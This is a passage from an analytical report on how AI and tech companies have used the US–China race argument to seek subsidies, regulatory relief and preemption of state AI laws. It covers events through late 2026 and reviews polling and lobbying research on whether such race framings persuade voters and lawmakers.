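The relaxation was only partial. China strengthened its antitrust law in 2022, while the relaxation was under way, and in January 2026 regulators opened a monopoly investigation into Trip.com, the largest Chinese travel site. The AI Now Institute reports a view that the campaign was mainly a way for the state to reassert control over private companies. If so, the campaign is weak evidence of whether China considers competition good for innovation, but it still contradicts the claim that Chinese companies face no restraint.

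Sandberg's prediction, taken literally, has held up. Chinese regulators made Ant move its consumer lending into a separate company, but they didn't break up any of the country's tech giants. The United States hasn't broken up any of its tech giants either. In September 2025, a judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopoly declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

### Libra and the digital yuan

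In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt, which people would be able to send by phone. Officials in many countries feared it would help money launderers and weaken central banks. In October Zuckerberg told the House Financial Services Committee that China was moving quickly to launch something similar "in the coming months". He said Libra would extend America's financial leadership, and that this leadership was not guaranteed if America failed to innovate. He sought American regulators' approval rather than an exemption, and promised not to launch Libra anywhere until they gave it.

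He was about right on the date. China began testing a digital yuan in four cities in April 2020. It had been developing the currency since 2014, but Libra itself seems to have sped up the work, since a Chinese central bank official said in July 2019 that Facebook's plan was a reason to move faster.

Libra never launched. Its backers renamed it Diem, failed to win over American regulators, and sold what was left in January 2022 for about $200 million. Because oversight stopped the American project while the Chinese one went ahead, the predicted loss of leadership can be checked.

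By the end of November 2025, people had opened 230 million personal digital yuan wallets, and payments since the trials began totaled 16.7 trillion yuan ($2.4 trillion). By comparison, Chinese payment companies such as Alipay and WeChat Pay handled about 340 trillion yuan in 2023 alone. Cross-border payments on the main international platform that uses the digital yuan totaled about $55 billion. Private digital tokens tied to the dollar grew to more than $300 billion, while tokens tied to other currencies remain tiny in comparison. These dollar tokens are the version Zuckerberg said the world needed, but other companies supplied them, and Congress passed a law to regulate them in 2025.

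The GENIUS Act, the 2025 American law on stablecoins, prohibits issuers from paying interest on their tokens. In January 2026, China began letting banks pay interest on digital yuan. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange that wants to keep paying rewards on dollar tokens, warned that stricter American rules would help China.

### The race to 5G

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, was expected to need hundreds of thousands of small antennas on streetlights and utility poles, many of which belong to cities. Cities charged rent for the poles and took time to issue permits. In April 2018 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, published a study that ranked the United States third in readiness for 5G, behind China and South Korea. CTIA asked for more radio spectrum and for limits on what cities could demand.

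The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) granted the limits that September. It gave cities 60 days to decide on an antenna on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new pole, and treated yearly fees of up to $270 per antenna as reasonable. Commissioner Brendan Carr, who led the effort, said the order would save companies $2 billion and help the country win the race to 5G. Jessica Rosenworcel, who dissented from much of it, replied that no carrier had promised to spend the savings on places without good service. Cities sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the deadlines and fee limits but struck down most of the restrictions on what cities could require about the antennas' appearance.

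The United States launched 5G before China, but China has built a far larger network. Verizon started selling 5G phone service in April 2019, and the Chinese carriers followed in November. China had about 4.8 million 5G base stations at the end of 2025, while American carriers had about 430,000 cell sites of all generations at the end of 2023. The two counts use different units, and China has four times as many people, but neither difference explains a gap that large.

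The United States fell behind China in 5G because its carriers lacked middle frequencies, not because of city permits. The industry had cited a forecast of more than 800,000 small antennas in the United States by 2026. At the end of 2024, six years after the FCC removed the permit obstacles, there were roughly 200,000 outdoors. Carriers had planned to rely on very high frequencies, which carry a lot of data but only for a few hundred meters. They found it cheaper to use middle frequencies, which reach much farther and work from existing towers. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had correctly warned in April 2019 that China would lead because it was using middle frequencies, much of which the American government had reserved for the military and other users. The FCC auctioned a large block of these frequencies in the winter of 2020–2021 for $81 billion.

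The order may still have made some antennas cheaper or quicker to install, and national totals can't show how many. But it addressed a smaller problem than the one holding the country back.

In 2018, T-Mobile and Sprint asked the government to let them merge, partly on the grounds that it would help the United States lead in 5G. They said that together they could build a broad network on Sprint's mid-band spectrum sooner than either could alone. They merged in 2020, and T-Mobile did build such a network well before its competitors. The merger also left the country with one fewer national carrier. Officials had arranged for the satellite company Dish to replace Sprint, but in 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and gave up on running a full network of its own.

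CTIA had also argued that America had its app companies because it led in 4G, and that whichever country led in 5G would produce the next ones. China has had the larger 5G network for more than six years, but the best-known Chinese apps abroad, such as TikTok and the shopping app Temu, work well on 4G.

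## What AI developers have asked for in the name of competition with China

AI developers have cited competition with China when asking for public money, relief from rules and limits on foreign rivals. They asked for money first. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Transformer, which takes the story from The New Yorker, reports that one official later decided the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

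### The commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the head of Oracle, Safra Catz; the head of Amazon's cloud business, Andy Jassy; and senior people from Microsoft and Google. It worked largely in private until 2020, when a federal judge ruled in a privacy group's lawsuit that it had to open its meetings to the public.

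In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Relief from regulation was not a major theme, because hardly any AI regulation existed in 2021.

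Some of the commission's members were advising the government to buy more of what their companies sold. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The commission probably wasn't the reason, because the Pentagon had been planning a large cloud purchase since 2017. Smaller suppliers made the same case. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His claim can't be checked without knowing what kind of spending he meant, and the United States was far ahead in private investment.

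The commission's advice on export controls stayed influential the longest. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the policy to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who later defended chip controls before the Senate on behalf of Anthropic.

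### California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, assess whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, and be able to shut it down. The state could have sued developers if their failure to meet these requirements led to such harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

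The website's claim leaves out several steps, but there was a plausible link through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers feared that the state would hold them responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. If American companies stopped releasing such models for that reason, users might turn to Chinese ones. Legislators partly addressed this concern with an amendment that shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model.

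OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, partly for national security reasons. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

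SB 1047 never became law, yet Chinese developers overtook American ones in open-weight models in 2025. The warning about China's position was right for this kind of model, but the bill cannot have been the cause.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had released its R1 model in January, as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document and finds that every proposal invokes the rivalry.

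On copyright, OpenAI asked the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works without permission, which American law may allow as "fair use". It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies cannot. OpenAI was right that an American copyright ruling would do little to stop Chinese companies from training on American books. Its claim that the race would be over was weaker, because developers without fair use could still buy licenses, as OpenAI had already done with several news publishers. Licensing the whole web would be impractical, though, so developers would lose some data.

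American developers have not had to find out how much losing fair use protection for training would hurt them. In June 2025, two federal judges ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. Anthropic still agreed that year to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies. The payment didn't keep it from building some of the most capable models of 2026, although a company with less money might have struggled more.

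OpenAI asked that developers get relief from state rules on frontier models in exchange for cooperating voluntarily with a federal agency. It cited the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by then, and argued that burdensome state laws would benefit China. But most state bills never pass, and many of the 781 were about matters such as deepfakes, so the number is a poor measure of how long compliance would delay a new model. State laws also generally apply to any company that does business in the state, including a Chinese one, though California would struggle to enforce its rules against a developer in China that offers its model as a free download.

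The infrastructure request had better support. OpenAI wanted special zones where companies could get permits for data centers and power plants faster, partly through shorter environmental review. China was adding generating capacity several times as fast as the United States. OpenAI would have wanted faster permits even without Chinese competitors, but in this case the gap was real and the proposal addressed it.

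The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained much of what OpenAI had asked for, including faster permits, more government use of AI and pressure on states not to regulate it. Many other companies had asked for the same things. The plan had no copyright provision, but when Trump presented it he said that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book, and that China wasn't paying.

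### Attempts to block state laws

On 8 May 2025 Altman told a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, and some Republican senators wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

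Supporters of preemption tried again in November, when House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump backed them and warned that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president can't repeal state laws, so the companies still needed Congress to preempt them.

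In June 2026 the proposals became more modest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the act would require frontier developers to report safety incidents, assess catastrophic risks and undergo independent audits, with duties varying by developer size. It would also replace state rules on these subjects with a national standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, welcomed the act's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

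Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Supporters of the ten-year ban had cited the same goal to argue for removing state rules without replacing them.

Neither version is close to becoming law. On 9 September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees in July. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that any bill Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire, and that Democrats will then control both houses.

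In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state laws could help China. In May 2026 people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company was now pushing for state-level regulation and that the White House had approved.

### The executive order of 2026

The order that Trump called off on 21 May 2026 was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company had kept it from general release. Binkley and O'Brien report that in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urgently summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model.

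Most of the draft order, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was about the government's own cyber defenses. It directed agencies to protect their networks and hire more cybersecurity specialists. It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The disputed part was a voluntary review of new models. The National Security Agency would use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was one of them and, if so, give the government access for up to 90 days. The developer would also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The draft placed the 90 days before release to these partners, not before public release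 as many news reports said, so the public might have waited longer. Under a separate clause, none of this could be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department already had agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. It calls the draft about as modest as a federal intervention in frontier AI could be.

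#### Who called the president

Reports agree that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, argued against the order to the president. According to Kahn, Sacks had attended official briefings on it that week and reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites Politico and other outlets in describing a Thursday morning call that surprised White House staff. Gizmodo, also citing Politico, reports that Sacks raised his concerns on Wednesday night.

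The Washington Post reported that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump and helped change his mind. Musk called this false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterward. Semafor's unnamed sources nevertheless credited all three men and said they had succeeded by appealing to allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Kahn and Semafor report that OpenAI supported the order, and Kahn adds that Anthropic did too.

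Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review would work like a license in practice, that a later administration could make it mandatory, and that this would slow American developers and give China an edge. His fear of licensing had some basis. A week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff had rebuked him for it. But Sacks's argument about China depended on that fear coming true, because a developer that saw a Chinese competitor catching up could have shortened or skipped a review that was still voluntary.

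According to Nextgov, Trump gave the American lead over China as his own reason and added that the order "could have been a blocker". One of the sources Frazier and Rozenshtein cite gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the China argument may only have given him a reason to do what he already preferred.

#### Whether 90 days was a real cost

Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted the order signed, but they accept that a 90-day window has a real drawback, because a developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. Someone could sincerely believe that early government access adds too little security to justify the delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubt that the government had enough staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. A backlog could have caused delays to build up from one model to the next.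 Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former Senate policy fellow, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing before release was reasonable but could come at a "very large cost" to the speed of development.

Another drawback was unrelated to China. The window came before release to trusted partners, so a full 90 days would have delayed access for the banks and utilities that needed the model to find flaws in their own systems.

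But officials could still delay a model after the order was dropped. Kahn notes press reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies when no order was in force. Developers had no written rules on when officials could delay a model or for how long. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect a serious AI cyberattack sooner or later, and think a government without a settled process would respond with hasty and much heavier rules.

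#### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change, noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), was the cut from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14. The signed version also adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, after the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had competed for weeks to control testing.

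Both versions open by crediting the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation", and both include the clause against licensing. The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay but not the fear that Sacks had reportedly raised, since a future president could make a 30-day review mandatory as easily as a 90-day one.

The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to Fortune (2026). Lennett quotes two critics who disagreed about what the order would do. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it could give officials growing control over how developers build and use AI.

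### Opposite requests from one premise

Anthropic and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, both argue that the United States must stay ahead of China, but they want opposite rules on chips. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists among the policies the company has promoted for years. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market and a reason to improve. Sacks agrees with Nvidia that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

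The two companies have different leads in mind. Anthropic means a lead in building the most capable models, which takes enormous numbers of chips, so every chip that China can't buy helps. Nvidia means a lead in supplying the technology that the world depends on, and that lead shrinks when China buys its chips from Huawei. Both could be right, because the controls may slow Chinese developers for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward. Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to decide the competition. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close, and Transformer observes that the case for cutting off China's chip supply is much weaker if they are right.

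Each company's position also suits its business. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors at no cost to Anthropic, but they have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Parekh writes that Amodei and Huang continued to disagree throughout 2026, and that Huang privately briefed two House committees in early December, two days before he was due at a public Senate hearing.

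Rivalry with China can also be a reason to regulate American developers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organizations. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, responded that the country had to make AI regulation a national priority at once. Murphy was worried about what China could do with American models, so a larger American lead would not have reassured him. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

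### Calls to slow down

Accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's, returned in the autumn of 2026 after Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both reacted favorably. In November Amodei proposed rules including one that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

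Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei was asking for a mandatory delay. In May, Sacks had reportedly helped to stop a voluntary delay of roughly the same length.

The charge is plausible. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a speed limit that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the leader ahead. Testing and paperwork are also a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. But a limit on using AI to build better AI most restricts the company with the best AI, which in late 2026 was Anthropic. Legislators can judge the charge by looking at whom a bill would cover, without settling what Amodei wants. A law that applied only to the few largest developers would do little to shut out startups.

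Karpf and Sacks distrust Amodei for much the same reason, Anthropic's stake in the result, but Sacks sees it as a reason to reject the rules and Karpf sees it as a reason not to let the industry police itself. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and he calls the present race among barely regulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

### Research on who promoted the race

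Two papers examine where the idea of an AI race with China came from. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and then *When the Chips are Down* with Liu, Snell and Hashim. One of these co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the second paper.

The article describes two groups that spoke of a race with China but wanted different policies. Under Biden, a network of researchers, foundations and think tanks worried that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and favored cutting off China's access to chips. Under Trump, influence passed to investors and companies that wanted fewer rules and more exports.

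The article uses public statements, lobbying material, interviews with China specialists, and records of who funded or employed whom, and it compares American claims with Chinese policy. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously. The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require, according to the article.

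Collecting examples is a good way to show who made the argument and who stood to gain, but a much less good way to show what the argument achieved. The examples don't establish how often companies relied on other arguments or what officials would have decided without this one. Funding ties are also common on every side of AI policy. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for the program that employs the article's author. The same foundation funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. The author therefore had some reason to be lenient toward the foundation, but names it as one of the promoters. Hashim, a co-author of the paper, is also Transformer's editor, so the publication was reporting on its own editor's research.

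People who think the rivalry is real can accept most of these findings and still disagree about what they mean. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba's AI business and Zhipu AI have all said that they want to build AGI, whatever the government's plans contain. Transformer replies that their spending is a fraction of what American companies invest. But it also quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that betting everything on computing power makes little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money. If a chip shortage is holding these companies back, their low spending is weak evidence of what they would do with more chips, and supporters of export controls can take it as a sign that the controls work. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already answered the point about government plans by predicting that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI later.

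People can believe in the rivalry with China and still support oversight. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", but he was also reportedly part of a group in the administration that wanted the May order signed.

### The same argument in China

Some people in China argue that strict rules would leave their country behind the United States. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Beijing regulates its AI companies lightly partly because it wants them to compete with American ones. When regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, they added a statement that the state gives equal weight to development and security. Chinese developers have had less reason than American ones to complain about rules in public, and doing so would be riskier for them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder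 of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American export ban on advanced chips.

American race framings can also strengthen the case against AI rules in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China.

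## Whether race framings persuade voters and lawmakers

Many Americans already believe that China is ahead in AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, while only 12 percent said the United States was (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. The best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones at the time. People who use AI chatbots were more likely than others to put the United States first, but the two groups were equally likely to put China first.

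This belief predates the AI industry's recent campaigns. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans to rate either the United States' or China's AI research against that of other industrialized countries. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 46 percent of those asked about the United States called its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 percent of those asked about China.

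Most people also want the United States to lead, though how strongly depends on how pollsters ask. In the Pew survey, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. That 72 percent is close to the 77 percent of Pew's respondents who considered leadership at least somewhat important.

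RAND, which initiated its survey and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because people could rate leadership a 10 without giving anything up for it. Support also varies by party and age. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered leadership extremely or very important, as did 56 percent of people over 64 and 26 percent of those under 30.

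### When people have to choose

Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored stricter rules than opposed them. The firm published the poll under its own name and mentioned no outside sponsor.

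It had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters preferred stricter rules at home even if those made American companies less competitive. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but safety mattered more to them.

This is the most direct evidence that race framings fail to win over most voters. But respondents only had to accept that the country might lose its lead, which is much milder than the Chinese domination that some politicians warn about. Only about one in eight adults told Pew that the United States had a lead, so many respondents may not have thought they were giving up much.

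We also can't tell from a majority for stricter rules how many people the mention of China swayed. Suppose that 75 percent of voters want stricter rules when the question doesn't mention China, and 55 percent when it does. The race framing would then have lowered support by 20 points and still left a majority in favor. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to put each version of the question to a random half of the sample.

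*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article from March 2026, describes another poll, which found more support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright than for the view that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens, commissioned the poll. The comparison is weaker than a forced choice because people can agree with all of these statements, and the results don't show which they would give up.

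### Experiments on voters and legislators

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an experiment on race messages. All respondents first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article quoted a senior national-security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
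- An article about risk quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer. The article about risk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, the only clear effect among six comparisons.

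The nationalist article may have failed because everyone, including the people who read no article, had just been told about the arms race. The experiment could therefore measure the added effect of the article, but not the effect of the race framing itself. Its questions also covered military spending and cooperation, not rules for companies. Respondents didn't see the two policies as opposites, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI.

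Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested opinions about regulation itself. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them in the United States, pairs of hypothetical proposals with randomly varied features. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest, while in China it was too weak to be statistically significant. It was also weaker among well-educated managers and professionals with high incomes, a group that includes many legislators. But none of the proposals mentioned a foreign rival, so the experiment doesn't show how a warning about China would affect the preference for safety.

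In an experiment for *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China, or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match. Others offered expert information or only background on the think tank. The Living Library reports that legislators who got a story were 30 percent more engaged than those who got only the background. The researchers measured engagement by clicks on the material and by webinar sign-ups and attendance.

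In an LSE blog post (2024) about the results, the researchers report that framings based on economic competitiveness and ethical harm engaged legislators equally, in both parties. A race framing therefore got legislators' attention, but so did an ethical framing that points toward more regulation. Opening an email about China also doesn't show that a legislator would vote against a safety bill.

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they told a random group of legislators or members of the public that a particular rule would help China and then measured support for the rule. Companies and campaigns may well have run such tests privately.

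### What lobbying research finds

Reframing a policy debate is hard. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, covers a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people involved and followed each issue for up to four years. Lobbyists often tried to shift the terms of debate, but only about one issue in twenty was noticeably reframed. Opponents answered each new argument, and officials who specialized in an issue had usually heard the arguments before. On most of the issues, policy did not change at all, and the side with more money had only a weak advantage.

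This seems to conflict with Kaufmann's account of how the Bush administration changed the question about Iraq. But a president can command the country's attention and decide which intelligence to release, while a trade association can do neither. Race framings may therefore work better when the government adopts them than when companies use them alone.

The same research is a reason for caution about crediting the China argument for the industry's successes. Defenders of existing policy usually win, and the companies that opposed new federal AI rules were defending existing policy, so they might have won with almost any argument. In 2025, when some of them needed Congress to act by blocking state AI laws, the China argument did not persuade the Senate.

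Lawmakers repeat the argument. Abiri quotes a House Republican who told a hearing, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Cruz later pushed for the limit on state AI laws and Cantwell fought it, so legislators can use the language of a race without supporting lighter rules.

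### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry also tried to influence who would sit in Congress, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise unlimited sums to campaign for or against candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with any candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave the network $125 million.

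A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm $40 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic did not allow its donations to be spent on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

#### The messages

The heads of Leading the Future called light regulation crucial in the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). WIRED (2026) reported that the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI, took this argument to the public by recruiting social media influencers and giving them sample lines. In one, the influencer says they just learned that China might get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

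The ads for candidates, by contrast, often didn't mention AI, according to Koltai's analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. NBC News found early ads about immigration enforcement and health care.

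Some ads did hint at the race. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing a "MAGA warrior" ad for Gober, which also mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" but did not name AI. Jessica Steinmann, another candidate backed by the network, promised on her website to cut regulations so that America would dominate China in AI, but her television ad mentioned only advancing "American innovation".

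The other camp used China too, so voters who wanted to beat China could have found a candidate in either camp. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First's Republican group ran ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict adversaries' access to AI chips. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat whom Public First's network supported, wanted to use export controls to win the AI race and to leave state AI laws in place.

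#### The results

In March, Leading the Future's candidates won all three of the Republican primaries covered in Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), in seats that Republicans were almost certain to hold. The network then chose three other reliably Republican districts, and Fox News noted that Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates. Because the network picks favorites, its candidates would often win regardless of its ads.

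The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Some of the attacks on Bores were about work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, did for the immigration agency ICE. It is therefore hard to infer from the result what the district's voters thought of AI rules, let alone of competition with China.

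By the autumn the networks had become cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

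It is easy to read too much into the defeats, as it is with the victories. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centers. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. If Republicans backed by the pro-safeguards side also lost, the national swing against their party explains the defeats better than their views on AI do.

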